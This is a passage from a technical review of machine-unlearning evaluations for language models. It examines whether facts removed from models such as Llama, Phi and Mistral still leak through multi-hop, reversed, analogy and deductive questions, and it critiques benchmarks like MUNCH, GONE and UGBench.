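An answer can rank first without being likely, because it only has to be more likely than the alternatives. The model may still begin its reply in another way or fail to carry its reasoning from one hop to the next. Phrasing also matters. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored only 47.9 on the control questions in a related test where it answered them one hop at a time, although some refusals lowered that score.

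Llama's written answers support the main finding. After NPO, overlap on multi-hop questions that depend on a removed fact was 29.1, almost the same as before. Overlap on direct questions was 51.2 for removed facts and 74.0 for kept facts, so the unlearning had affected the direct answers but not the multi-hop ones.

The results for Phi are less clear. Gradient ascent roughly halved its overlap on the dependent questions, from 52.6 to 26.6, but overlap on the control questions fell almost as much, from 53.8 to 30.8. After DPO, Phi ranked the correct answer first for 91.1 percent of the dependent questions, yet its written answers scored 6.7, presumably because it usually refused. It scored only 9.8 on the control questions, so the refusals had spread to multi-hop questions it should have answered.

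The 46-point minimum for Phi is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see. When Phi wrote out its answers after gradient ascent, it scored lower on multi-hop questions (26.6) than on direct ones (37.9), so the same subtraction gives no evidence of a leak. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could still recover the answers, which matters for a developer who has promised to remove the information.

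### A filter that refuses dependent questions

Choi and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call MUNCH, for multi-hop unlearning via uncertainty threshold. It relies on the fact that a model usually finds a removed fact surprising when it appears directly, even if it still gets through a longer question. MUNCH works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into single-hop questions. One of their examples becomes "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
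2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers these in order, with the earlier questions and answers in its prompt.
3. The unlearned model scores each answer by its negative log-likelihood, −log p(answer), which is high when the model finds the answer improbable.
4. The system compares each score with a threshold that Choi and colleagues chose to separate forget-set facts from retained ones.
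5. If any answer is over the threshold, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the answer to the last question.

The system first checks each single-hop question against a stored list of the removed facts. When it finds a close match, it skips the scoring.

For Llama after NPO, MUNCH reduced the share of extractable answers from 90.0 to 7.4 percent on dependent questions and from 95.4 to 86.2 percent on control questions. For Phi after gradient ascent, the share fell from 80.9 to 10.1 percent on dependent questions and from 85.3 to 73.2 percent on controls. Choi and colleagues compared MUNCH with MeLLo, a knowledge-editing method that looks up each intermediate answer in a store of facts. They changed MeLLo to refuse when it found a match. On Llama, this version left 17.5 percent of dependent answers and 84.8 percent of control answers extractable.

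Some loss on the control questions is hard to avoid, because wrongly flagging a single hop blocks the whole chain. If the system wrongly flagged 5 percent of single-hop questions, independently, it would refuse about 10 percent of harmless two-hop questions and 19 percent of harmless four-hop questions. Losses were larger in some other tests. With 1,046 facts removed, applying MUNCH after NPO lowered Llama's control score from 84.1 to 67.3 percent.

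MUNCH only filters the model's answers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-hop knowledge stays in the weights, where an attacker may be able to extract it. The system also has to keep the original model running to produce the provisional answers, and store a list of the facts to be forgotten. This might be acceptable for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop discussing something, but it is a poor way to meet a person's request to have their data erased, and it offers no protection if someone copies the weights.

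The results are still some evidence that the unlearned models distinguish removed facts from kept ones, because otherwise their scores could not have helped to separate the two. NPO affected the direct answer "Elon Musk", while "Pretoria" remained easy to extract. How much the scores contributed is uncertain, because MUNCH's results combine them with the list of stored facts.

### Building questions from what the model knows

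Shah and colleagues wanted to test whether unlearning had removed everything a model had learned about a person. A fixed set of questions may miss much of what a particular model has learned, so they started from the person and used the model's own output to build a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are people and things and the links are facts.

They first gave the model a name, such as Stephen King, and asked it a range of questions, including about his work, his connections to others and lesser-known details. A language model turned the replies into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then asked about each new name in the triples, so a question about *The Shining* might lead to Jack Torrance. To limit the growth of the resulting graph, they made each round 0.8 times the size of the one before. The average graph had about 58 nodes after the first round,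 104 after the second and 141 after the third.

The target model's outputs also determined which facts were relevant to King and should be unlearned along with him, and whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", referred to the same person. Paths through the finished graph became the multi-hop questions.

This makes the test easy to apply to any well-known person, and the graphs covered 78 percent of the questions in RWKU, the celebrity benchmark. But the model also supplies the reference answers, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the model's earlier output, even if that output was false. The approach also needs a model that readily generates text about the subject. Shah and colleagues found it much harder to elicit specialist knowledge, such as the hazardous material in WMDP. Their results don't cover indirect use of such knowledge, which is the most worrying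 kind.

### More hops, more correct answers

They tested twelve unlearning methods on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with RWKU's celebrities as targets. The twelve were gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of protection for retained knowledge, plus task vectors, unlearning via logit difference (ULD) and in-context unlearning. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

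| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Facts one link from the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| Average of the twelve methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 16.3 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 65.3 |
| DPO alone | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 49.7 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |

With all twelve methods, accuracy after unlearning rose from one-hop to two-hop questions and again from two-hop to three-hop. The original model showed the opposite trend, with its lowest accuracy on three-hop questions. Average accuracy after unlearning was 20 percent of the original model's on one-hop questions, 28 percent on two-hop and 40 percent on three-hop.

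Shah and colleagues meant to ask the unlearned model only questions that the original model could answer. But the original model's baseline score was not 100 percent throughout, so some questions it couldn't answer evidently passed the filter, most of them with three hops.

Accuracy also rose with each added hop for all twelve methods on two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and IBM's Granite 3.2. Average accuracy for one, two and three hops was 23.1, 30.3 and 37.3 percent on Phi-4-mini, and 19.8, 27.2 and 32.7 percent on Granite 3.2.

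This consistency is impressive, but it rests on less independent evidence than the number of results suggests. Each run removed 1 percent of the targets, which is two of RWKU's 200 celebrities, so an average over three runs covers at most six people. The methods were probably also tested on many of the same questions. If a few of those were easy to answer without the removed fact, all twelve methods would appear to leak. The differences for a single method can also be small. With about 100 questions of each kind, plain gradient ascent's rise from 19.3 to 23.8 percent could easily be chance.

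The multi-hop questions changed the methods' scores more than their order. Shah and colleagues' ranking of the twelve methods by how well each forgot largely agreed with RWKU's own, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Some agreement was likely because their forgetting score averages one-, two- and three-hop accuracy, so direct questions account for a third of it. Still, without the multi-hop questions, a developer would probably have chosen a similar method but would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

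### Whether Jack Torrance leads straight to King

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the removed person is usually the answer, though at least one three-hop question is about the author's wife. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a description leads the model to recall a forgotten name. Choi and colleagues' questions can instead use the removed fact to reach another answer, such as a continent or a birthplace, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

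If the model did follow the chain, the two-hop question about Torrance should be harder than the direct question about *The Shining*. It needs the link from Torrance to *The Shining* as well as the link from *The Shining* to King. The scores allow a rough check. After unlearning, the models answered 20.1 percent of direct questions and 61.7 percent of questions about neighbouring facts, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is. If success on the two links were independent, the model would get through both about

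0.201 × 0.617 = 12.4 percent

of the time. The actual figure was 27.0 percent. The calculation is crude, since the questions came from separate samples and the neighbouring facts were not always the ones in the chains. But it is hard to explain the higher score if the model was using each fact only as well as it could state it.

One possible explanation is the shortcut from Torrance's name to King's. Torrance exists only in King's novel and works based on it, so texts that mention him are likely to mention King too. The same is true of Pennywise, the antagonist in another of Shah and colleagues' examples. Unlearning that focused on sentences about who wrote which book might not remove these connections.

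Alternatively, the authorship fact may have survived, and whatever blocked it on direct questions may not have worked on the two-hop question. Shah and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which direct and two-hop questions rely on different layers of the network. The model reveals the name in either case, but only if the authorship fact survived would the model still be using it.

When the experimenters replaced the intermediate names in the two-hop questions with aliases, average accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.4 percent. The rise was small, but it occurred for all twelve methods, while the original model's score hardly changed. This fits the idea that unlearning is tied to particular wording and works less well as a question differs more from that wording.

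In the other variation, worked examples prompted the model to solve the question one step at a time. Average accuracy was 26.9 percent, almost the same as before, and no method changed by more than 1.4 points. One might have expected a drop towards 20 percent, because a model that first writes "*The Shining*" and then has to name the author faces something very close to the direct question. The result could come from a pure shortcut from Torrance to King, since Torrance's name is still in the prompt, or from a stored fact that the examples make easier to reach. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need questions whose descriptions have no direct association with the target.

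Shah and colleagues repeated the test on TOFU's invented authors, for whom no association can come from pretraining. The average scores were 20.6 percent for one-hop questions, 26.8 for two-hop and 33.7 for three-hop, all within half a point of the results for real celebrities. Such similar averages are surprising for such different material, but at face value they show that pretraining associations are not the whole explanation.

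They don't rule out associations learned from TOFU itself. A single question-and-answer pair can mention an author, a book and a parent's occupation, and a model may connect any of them directly. There is some reason to suspect this, because the model answered 86.3 percent of the two-hop questions before unlearning, whereas Balesni and colleagues found that models did no better than chance when they had to combine two invented facts, learned separately, without writing out their reasoning. The published comparison has no reference model to show how many of the questions can be guessed.

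Shah and colleagues also tried the Harry Potter books from MUSE, after adapting their procedure to material that fans discuss widely elsewhere. After gradient ascent, the model answered 9.2 percent of one-hop questions, 20.5 percent of two-hop questions and 26.4 percent of three-hop questions, even though it scored zero on MUSE's own tests for remembered text and remembered facts. This gap is weak evidence that the older tests missed a leak, because the two sets of scores can hardly describe the same model in the same condition. The MUSE score for retained knowledge was also zero, while 65.8 percent of neighbouring facts had survived according to Shah and colleagues' own questions.

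### What happened to nearby facts

Unlearning also affected facts it should have left alone. On average, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 61.7 percent for facts one link away from the removed ones, and from 98.1 to 67.7 percent for facts two links away. In the King example, the fact that Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* is one link away, and Torrance's occupation is two links away.

Training that protected retained knowledge reduced this damage considerably but had little effect on the leaks. With NPO, accuracy on facts one link away rose from 47.1 to 65.3 percent, while accuracy on two-hop questions about the target rose only from 22.9 to 24.8 percent. In-context unlearning was among the best methods at suppressing two-hop answers, with 19.2 percent accuracy, but it kept only 34.2 percent of the facts one link away. It had little effect on accuracy for general questions about the same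 kinds of relation (still 93.4 percent), such as who is married to whom. The prompt seems to have made the model avoid anything close to the target.

The average model lost more than a third of the nearby facts that it should have kept, and still answered more than a quarter of the two-hop questions that it should have failed. Stronger unlearning of the same kind may reduce the number of two-hop questions the model can still answer, but it is likely to remove more of the nearby facts too.

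### Later tests

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tried to measure the leak and the damage together. They drew facts from Wikidata, trained the models to forget them through direct questions only, and then tested chains of two and three hops. The retained facts they used to check for damage were about the same subjects but had no short path to the removed answer. Their score subtracts ROUGE-L overlap from 1, so a higher score means more forgetting. The table gives the overlap itself, out of 100, for comparison with the earlier results:

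| | Direct | Multi-hop | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before unlearning | 92.6 | 88.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 after NPO | 36.5 | 59.4 | 93.8 |
| Mistral before unlearning | 74.7 | 41.8 | 65.3 |
| Mistral after gradient ascent | 1.5 | 22.2 | 83.4 |
| Mistral after NPO | 0.8 | 0.2 | 71.7 |

The results for Llama 3 support the two earlier studies, and this time the removed facts still show up in the model's written answers. After unlearning with NPO, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell by well over half on direct questions but by only a third on multi-hop questions.

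Gradient ascent on Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, is an even clearer case. The model almost completely stopped giving the removed facts but kept about half of its original multi-hop overlap. It could still answer questions about retained facts. Choi and colleagues had found that gradient ascent without retain-set training badly damaged their models. Mistral may have avoided this because Dahal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

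With NPO, however, Mistral's leak disappeared. Its overlap on multi-hop questions fell to 0.2, and its score on retained facts was slightly higher than before unlearning. Training only on direct questions can evidently prevent a leak through multi-hop questions. It helped that Mistral was weak on multi-hop questions to begin with, so there was less to suppress.

The test can't show whether NPO removed only the intended facts from Mistral. All sixteen chain patterns end in a country, a capital city or a language. One goes from a film to its director and then to the director's country. If NPO had made the model bad at naming countries, it would have failed these questions even if it still had the removed facts. Dahal and colleagues kept citizenship, capitals and official languages out of the retained facts so that the model couldn't use them to infer a removed answer. As a result, their damage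 score would miss this problem. Multi-hop questions about retained facts, like those Choi and colleagues included, would have detected it.

The same patterns also let a model take shortcuts. A film often comes from its director's country, so a model can infer that country from the film's without knowing who the director is. This may explain some of the overlap that remained on Llama 3 and under gradient ascent.

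Dahal and colleagues also propose a method, NEDS, which combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten closely related facts for each removed one. This is meant to lower the probability of the removed fact while preserving the related ones. In their main results for Llama 3, overlap fell to zero on both direct and multi-hop questions and was 69.8 on retained facts, with no refusals. They take this as a sign that NEDS removes knowledge instead of hiding it.

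Further tests in the same paper make that hard to accept. The average probability that the model assigned to correct multi-hop answers dropped only from 0.882 to 0.753, so the facts may still be in the weights even if the model never writes the answers. These probabilities are also odd, because they rose for direct questions after gradient ascent, which trains the model to lower them. In a separate check of how NEDS performs with badly chosen neighbours, the ordinary version scored 0.062 for forgetting on direct questions and 0.223 on multi-hop questions, while the main results give 1.000 for both. Until someone reproduces the main results, NEDS is weak evidence that a method can stop models from using unlearned facts in multi-hop questions.

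Recent tests by Qian and colleagues also gave mixed results. Models forgot chain questions less than direct ones in ten of the 18 combinations of model and unlearning method, and more in the other eight. Task vectors, the method that leaked the most in Shah and colleagues' experiment, suppressed answers to chain questions better than answers to direct ones on all three models in Qian and colleagues' tests.

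## Reversals, analogies and other forms of inference

In most of the multi-hop tests, a model must follow a chain from one fact to the next. People also use facts by applying a general rule to a case, eliminating alternatives, or noticing that two things have something in common. Qian and colleagues built their benchmark to find out whether a removed fact that can no longer be recovered through one kind of reasoning can still be recovered through another.

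### One removed fact in six forms

The researchers took four forms of inference from LogicBench, an earlier test of logical reasoning, and added two of their own. They dropped LogicBench's other five rules because those only combine simpler rules or rearrange a statement. The table shows all six forms applied to one removed fact, that Elon Musk is the chief executive of Tesla, using questions made up for illustration.

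| Form | Pattern | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining (hypothetical syllogism) | A → B and B → C, so A → C | Where was Tesla's chief executive born? | Pretoria |
| Applying a rule (modus ponens) | A → B and A, so B | At this conference, each company's chief executive gives its talk. Who gives Tesla's? | Elon Musk |
| Swapping an equivalent name (Leibniz's law) | x = y and A(x), so A(y) | Who is the chief executive of the company once called Tesla Motors? | Elon Musk |
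| Intersecting conditions (conjunctive composition) | x is in A and x is in B, so x is in both | Who is the chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX? | Elon Musk |
| Eliminating alternatives (disjunctive syllogism) | A or B, and not A, so B | Tesla's chief executive is Tim Cook, Mary Barra or Elon Musk. It is not Cook or Barra. Who is it? | Elon Musk |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence (modus tollens) | A → B and not B, so not A | Whoever runs Tesla was born in Pretoria. Ann was not. What follows? | Ann does not run Tesla |

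In the chain, the removed fact is a premise. In the next four forms it supplies the answer, Musk's name.

The forms also differ in how much they depend on the fact. A model can answer the intersection question from SpaceX alone. The elimination question contains its own answer, and so does the question about Ann, which states both premises. The experimenter could leave out the rule and ask whether Ann, who was born in Oslo, might be Tesla's chief executive. The model would then have to recall who runs Tesla and where he was born. But "no" is the right answer for almost anyone, so a model could guess it.

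Some of the examples that Qian and colleagues drew from the Harry Potter books have the same weaknesses. In one, the question is what the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common. If the removed fact is that Hedwig is an owl, the model can still answer from the fact that Pigwidgeon is one. In another, the question is what Hagrid and "the giant" share, and the answer is that both are giants. The backward example has two premises, that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that X won't learn it, and the question is what follows. A reader who has never heard of Dumbledore could answer it. In the elimination example, Scrimgeour is ruled out as Minister and the expected answer is "Fudge", though the books have other ministers too.

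Three graduates checked a sample of 50 questions of each form and gave average quality scores of 98.4 out of 100 to the questions based on MQuAKE and 99.2 to those based on Harry Potter. Like the automated checks, their review tested only whether each question breaks down into the intended single facts.

### What forget quality measures

Qian and colleagues call their relative score "forget quality". It is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before, so 100 percent means no correct answers remain and zero means no change. Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 82.9 percent of the direct questions in MQuAKE and 65.8 percent of the multi-hop ones. The other two models, Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 60.6 and 64.3 percent of the multi-hop questions.

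Forget quality doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose a model can answer a share g of the questions without the removed fact, and its accuracy before unlearning was b. If unlearning removes the fact perfectly and damages nothing else, forget quality can only reach

1 − g/b.

With two candidates, g is about 0.5. If b was 0.8, perfect removal would score 37.5 percent and look like a serious leak. If the question rules out every candidate but one, a model can answer correctly by reading the question carefully, so perfect removal would score zero. A high score would then show that the model had lost the ability to read the question.

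### Results by form

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods. Four are gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and RMU. The other two are recent:

- Prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) works on the first words of a sensitive answer. It evens out the model's scores for the likeliest next words, so that the model has no clear way to begin.
- Attention shifting (AS) changes how much weight the model gives to each word of its input. It reduces the weight on important words in the forget set and increases it on important words in the retain set.

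They tuned the settings separately for each method on each model, looking for real forgetting without a collapse in general ability. These are the forget quality scores for Llama, in percent:

| | Direct | Chain | Rule | Other name | Intersection | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
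| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| AS | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Task vectors score 59.0 on direct questions and 63.5 on chains, but only 27.6 on backward questions. Qian and colleagues use this case to argue that testing with chains alone can make unlearning look much better than it is. Part of the gap may come from backward questions that the model can answer from their wording.

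The pattern varies by model. The next table gives each model's average across the six methods. For each form of question, it also shows in how many of the 18 combinations of model and method forgetting was more thorough than on direct questions.

| | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Forgotten more than direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | 46 | 46 | |
| Chain | 39 | 41 | 47 | 8 |
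| Rule | 20 | 42 | 45 | 6 |
| Other name | 65 | 38 | 40 | 7 |
| Intersection | 72 | 49 | 38 | 13 |
| Elimination | 55 | 35 | 26 | 5, and one tie |
| Backward | 21 | 45 | 35 | 6 |

Across all six forms, unlearning suppressed answers to indirect questions less than answers to direct ones in 62 of 108 comparisons, and more in 45. This is a weak tendency for unlearned facts to leak through indirect questions, and it depends on the form. Unlearning usually suppressed answers to intersection questions more than answers to direct ones. Answers to backward questions were among the hardest to suppress on Llama, but on the smaller Qwen model backward questions scored about the same as direct ones.

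### Why forgetting a chain can be a side effect

Only eight of the 18 differences between chains and direct questions are larger than 10 points, and in five of those eight the model forgot the chain less than the direct question.

A lower score on chains and a higher one don't carry equal weight as evidence. To answer a two-hop chain in the intended way, a model needs the removed fact, the other fact and the ability to join them. Let k be the share of its accuracy on the removed facts that survives unlearning, and m the share that survives of everything else it needs. If the two are independent, forget quality on the chain is

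1 − k × m.

If unlearning affects only the removed fact, m is 1 and the chain gets the same score as the direct question. If unlearning also damages the other fact or the model's ability to combine the two, m is smaller, and the fact looks more thoroughly forgotten when tested with the chain than with the direct question.

For task vectors on Llama, k is 0.41 and k × m is 0.365, so m is about 0.89. Losing 11 percent of the rest of the chain would be enough to explain the higher chain score. For gradient ascent on the same model, m is 0.61, which would be serious damage. The high chain score is not evidence in either case that the method removed the fact more deeply.

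For NPO on Llama, the same calculation gives m = 1.40. This would mean that unlearning made the model much better at the rest of the chain, which is unlikely. More probably, the model answered some chains without needing to be able to state the fact, using either a shortcut or the stored fact itself. A chain score below the direct score is therefore better evidence of a leak than a chain score above it is of thorough removal. Small differences still mean little, because the calculation assumes that the direct questions and the chains involve equally well-known facts.

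### Elimination, and scores below zero

With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, elimination questions were the least or second least forgotten form on every model. The three methods' forget quality averaged 22.5 percent on elimination questions and 51.9 percent on direct ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that these methods have trouble suppressing reasoning by exclusion. Guessing could produce the same result, because every candidate that a question rules out makes the answer easier to guess. Qian and colleagues needed at least three possible values of a relation to build each question.

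Some scores are negative, which means that accuracy rose after unlearning. AS on Llama scored −54.8 percent on rule questions, so the model answered 1.548 times as many correctly as before. It must have answered fewer than 65 percent correctly before unlearning, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

Unlearning may have changed how the model answers, by making it hedge less or write more. When Qian and colleagues tried to recover forgotten answers by sampling and quantization, they told the language model grading the results to count an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, which favors longer answers. If they graded the six forms the same way, a model that gives long answers mentioning several names would score better than one that gives a single wrong name.

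### An odd split on Llama

PALU, RMU and AS change a model in quite different ways, but on Llama their scores divide the question forms into the same two groups. All three score above 60 percent on each of other names, intersections and elimination, and at most 33 percent on each of direct questions, chains, rules and backward questions.

After AS, Llama kept 94 percent of its original accuracy on direct questions but lost 72.5 percent of its accuracy on intersections. It could still state nearly all the facts it could before, so the loss of the removed facts can't explain the drop on intersections.

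The split follows how Qian and colleagues built the questions. They made the chain, rule and backward questions from pairs of facts in which the object of one is the subject of the other. For the other three, they needed a subject with an alias, two subjects that share an object, or a relation with several possible values. Most facts don't meet all these conditions, so the six sets probably test different facts. They may also have different kinds of answer. Differences in score between forms may therefore reflect the facts and the wording as much as the type of reasoning.

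Using the same removed facts in all six forms would solve this but make the test smaller. The benchmark has 500 questions per form from MQuAKE, so some could be dropped. The Harry Potter set is much smaller, with 50 questions per form according to a table in the paper, or 100 according to the text.

Intersection questions about retained facts would show whether a method had damaged Llama's ability to answer such questions. The benchmark measures general ability with Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which can miss this kind of damage. After RMU, Llama kept 99.2 percent of its original score on those tasks, but its accuracy on intersection questions fell by 87.9 percent.

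### Two figures for PALU

Qian and colleagues report conflicting results for PALU on Llama. In their discussion of the MQuAKE results, they put its forget quality at 93.0 percent and call it the best of the six methods. But their table gives it 21.0 percent on direct questions, far below gradient ascent's 72.0. The 93.0 percent can't be an average of PALU's scores in the table, because the highest score in its row for Llama is 80.6 percent.

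The same passage gives PALU's robustness against recovery as 87.1 percent, which matches the recovery table. Robustness is 100 minus the highest recovery rate, which was 12.9 percent. Only the table of forget quality is inconsistent with the discussion. That table doesn't name its dataset, and its figures may come from the Harry Potter questions or from another run with different settings. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

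The conflict affects the comparison of chains with direct questions, because all three models forgot the chains less thoroughly after PALU. Without PALU, the models forgot the chains more thoroughly in 8 of the remaining 15 combinations, which is a small majority instead of a minority. If the figure of 93.0 is right, it came with a large loss in reasoning, since Llama kept only 49.9 percent of its score on Big Bench Hard after PALU. A model that has lost half its reasoning ability will fail many indirect questions even if it still remembers the facts.

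### Asking for the fact in reverse

The six forms leave out a simpler change, reversing the relation. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Stephen King wrote *The Shining* by training it to be less likely to give his name when asked "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A user can still ask which novels King wrote, and the training doesn't directly make the model less likely to name *The Shining* in reply.

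For someone whose beliefs are consistent, the two probabilities are tied together by Bayes' theorem:

p(book | author) = p(author | book) × p(book) ÷ p(author).

If the probability of King given *The Shining* fell to a hundredth of its old value and the last two terms stayed the same, the probability of *The Shining* given King would also have to fall to a hundredth. But a language model works out its answer to each prompt separately, and its training doesn't force the answers to agree. Unlearning a fact in one direction may therefore leave it intact in the other.

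Language models often can't reverse a fact that they learned in only one direction, which can make unlearning look more successful than it was. If a model couldn't answer the reversed question before unlearning, its failure afterwards isn't evidence that the method worked, so an experimenter has to ask the question both before and after.

Reversed questions can also have many right answers. King has written dozens of novels, and a model that lists ten of them without *The Shining* may not have forgotten it. Experimenters could choose relations with only one answer in both directions, such as marriage, or they could measure how much unlearning changes the probability the model assigns to the title and compare this with the change for King's other novels.

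Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, treat reversed questions as part of what unlearning should cover. They argue that a model should forget the implicit knowledge connected with its training examples as well as the examples themselves. Their benchmark, UGBench, covers 13 unlearning methods, which a later version of the paper increases to 15, on three datasets. It has four kinds of related question:

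- **Rephrased** questions ask for the same fact in other words.
- **Subject-replaced** questions refer to the subject in another way, much like the equivalent names in the benchmark of Qian and colleagues.
- **Relation-reversed** questions start from the object and ask for the subject.
- **One-hop reasoned** questions require one more step of reasoning beyond the removed fact. In the terms used for the other tests, these are two-hop questions.

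Only the one-hop reasoned questions need a second fact about the world. The others help identify problems that could be mistaken for indirect use if a test had only multi-hop questions. If a model answers the rephrased question correctly, its unlearning was tied to particular words, and a correct answer to a longer question may have the same cause. If it fails every rewording but still answers the one-hop reasoned question correctly, there is stronger evidence that it used a shortcut or the stored fact. Asking all four questions about the same fact is more informative than comparing four separate averages.

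Wang and colleagues also propose PERMU, a method that uses perturbations to extend forgetting to these related questions. To judge whether such a method succeeds, an experimenter would also need to ask all four kinds of question about retained facts, because a model that had become bad at reversals in general would pass the reversal test.

Jin and colleagues' celebrity benchmark and Dahal and colleagues' *GONE* also include reversed questions. A correct answer shows that the model can recall the fact from the other direction, but not that it can reason with it.

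### What a test of analogies would need

To complete an analogy, a model must find the relation between two things and apply it to a third. Qian and colleagues survey seven earlier unlearning benchmarks and mention no analogy tests in their descriptions of them. None of their own six forms is an analogy either.

Whether an analogy tests a removed fact depends on where the fact stands in it. Take the fact that King wrote *The Shining* again:

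1. "*The Shining* is to Stephen King as *Dracula* is to whom?" This states the removed pair outright, so the model only has to recognize that King is an author and recall that Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula*.
2. "*Dracula* is to Bram Stoker as *The Shining* is to whom?" This asks for the removed fact, but an example conveys the relation and the word "wrote" never appears. It would be a good way to find out whether the model has merely learned to refuse questions about who wrote what.
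3. "*Dracula* is to Ireland as *The Shining* is to which country?" Here the model has to go through both authors to reach their countries, so the removed fact is a premise that the question doesn't ask for.

Only the question about countries tests indirect use, and it does so poorly. Because *The Shining* is set in Colorado, a model could answer "the United States" without using any information about who wrote it. The intended relation is also unclear, because *Dracula* is set mostly in England and Transylvania, so its connection to Ireland is not obvious.

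Invented facts would avoid most of this. An experimenter could teach a model the favourite novels of several hundred made-up people, such as *Dracula* for Ana and *The Shining* for Kevin, and then ask, "Ana is to Bram Stoker as Kevin is to whom?" Nothing in the model's earlier training would connect this Kevin with Stephen King, the author of *The Shining*. To answer in the intended way, the model would have to work out that Stoker wrote Ana's favourite novel and then find the author of Kevin's.

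The experimenter would then make the model forget Kevin's favourite novel and ask again. Several controls would be necessary:

- The model must be able to solve such analogies before unlearning, and many models may fail, since each question joins four facts. Allowing written reasoning would help, but the experimenter would then have to check whether the model writes out the removed fact on the way.
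- The same analogies about people whose favourite novels the model should remember would show whether unlearning had damaged analogies in general.
- A reference model that never learned Kevin's favourite novel would show how often a well-known author is simply a lucky guess.
- Several examples in place of Ana alone would make the relation clear, so that a wrong answer isn't just a different reading of the question.

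With these in place, a model that fails to state Kevin's favourite novel but solves his analogy more often than the reference model would be using information it can't state.

### Inferences about related people and things

A fact about one person often makes something likely about another. If Mara grew up in Norway, her sister Lena probably speaks Norwegian. Unlike the conclusion of a chain, this one doesn't follow with certainty. A developer who removes Mara's home country for privacy may well care about such inferences, since anyone who learns that Lena speaks Norwegian can make a good guess about where Mara grew up.

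Existing tests that mention related people mostly measure how much knowledge a model has wrongly lost. FaithUn, one of the benchmarks that Qian and colleagues survey, has 4,671 questions about unrelated facts that happen to have the same answer as a removed one. For example, a model that forgets that one person is Norwegian should still know that another is. Shah and colleagues' questions about neighbouring facts also measure this kind of loss. A test of indirect use needs questions whose answers would change if the removed fact were different.

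Intersection questions come closest, because they involve two subjects that share a property. But they ask for a fact the model has learned about both subjects, so it can answer from either one. A proper test would introduce the related person only in the question, such as "Mara has a sister called Lena. What language does Lena probably speak at home?" The model then can't have stored anything about Lena during training.

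Scoring such answers as right or wrong doesn't make much sense, since Lena might have moved away at the age of two. An experimenter could instead train two copies of a model that differ in one fact. One copy learns that Mara grew up in Norway and the other that she grew up in Peru. Both then go through the same unlearning procedure and receive the same question about Lena. The influence of the removed fact is

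D = p(Norwegian, in the Norway copy) − p(Norwegian, in the Peru copy).

If unlearning erased the fact, D should be close to zero. If the Norway copy still gives Norwegian a higher probability, the removed fact is still affecting its answers, even if Norwegian is never its first choice. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05 before unlearning and 0.25 and 0.05 afterwards, D falls from 0.55 to 0.20, so about 36 percent of the influence remains.

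The comparison cancels out guesses that both copies can make, such as those based on the name Lena, but not clues that differ between the copies. If one copy's texts about Mara mention fjords and the other's mention the Andes, a model could infer her home country from those. The experimenter would have to keep everything else the same to measure only what remains of the removed fact. Testing many pairs of invented people, with the two countries swapped between copies, would show whether the difference was larger than expected by chance.

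## Removed facts that retained facts imply

The facts that a model retains sometimes imply the removed fact, whereas texts that mention fjords only suggest that Mara grew up in Norway. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) formally defined this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They call it "superficial unlearning" to remove a fact but leave others that imply it, and "deep unlearning" to remove enough to block the deduction.

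Their example concerns an invented family. A model knows three facts:

- k: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- a: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- b: Wyatt's father is Xavier.

If the developer makes the model forget only k, a user can still deduce k by asking who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are. Here the removed fact is the conclusion and the retained facts are the premises, whereas in most of the multi-hop tests the removed fact was one step toward a different answer.

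### What a set of facts implies

Let K be the set of facts that the model knows and R a set of rules, such as

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that the rules can derive from it, in any number of steps. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K \ U means the facts in K that are not in U.

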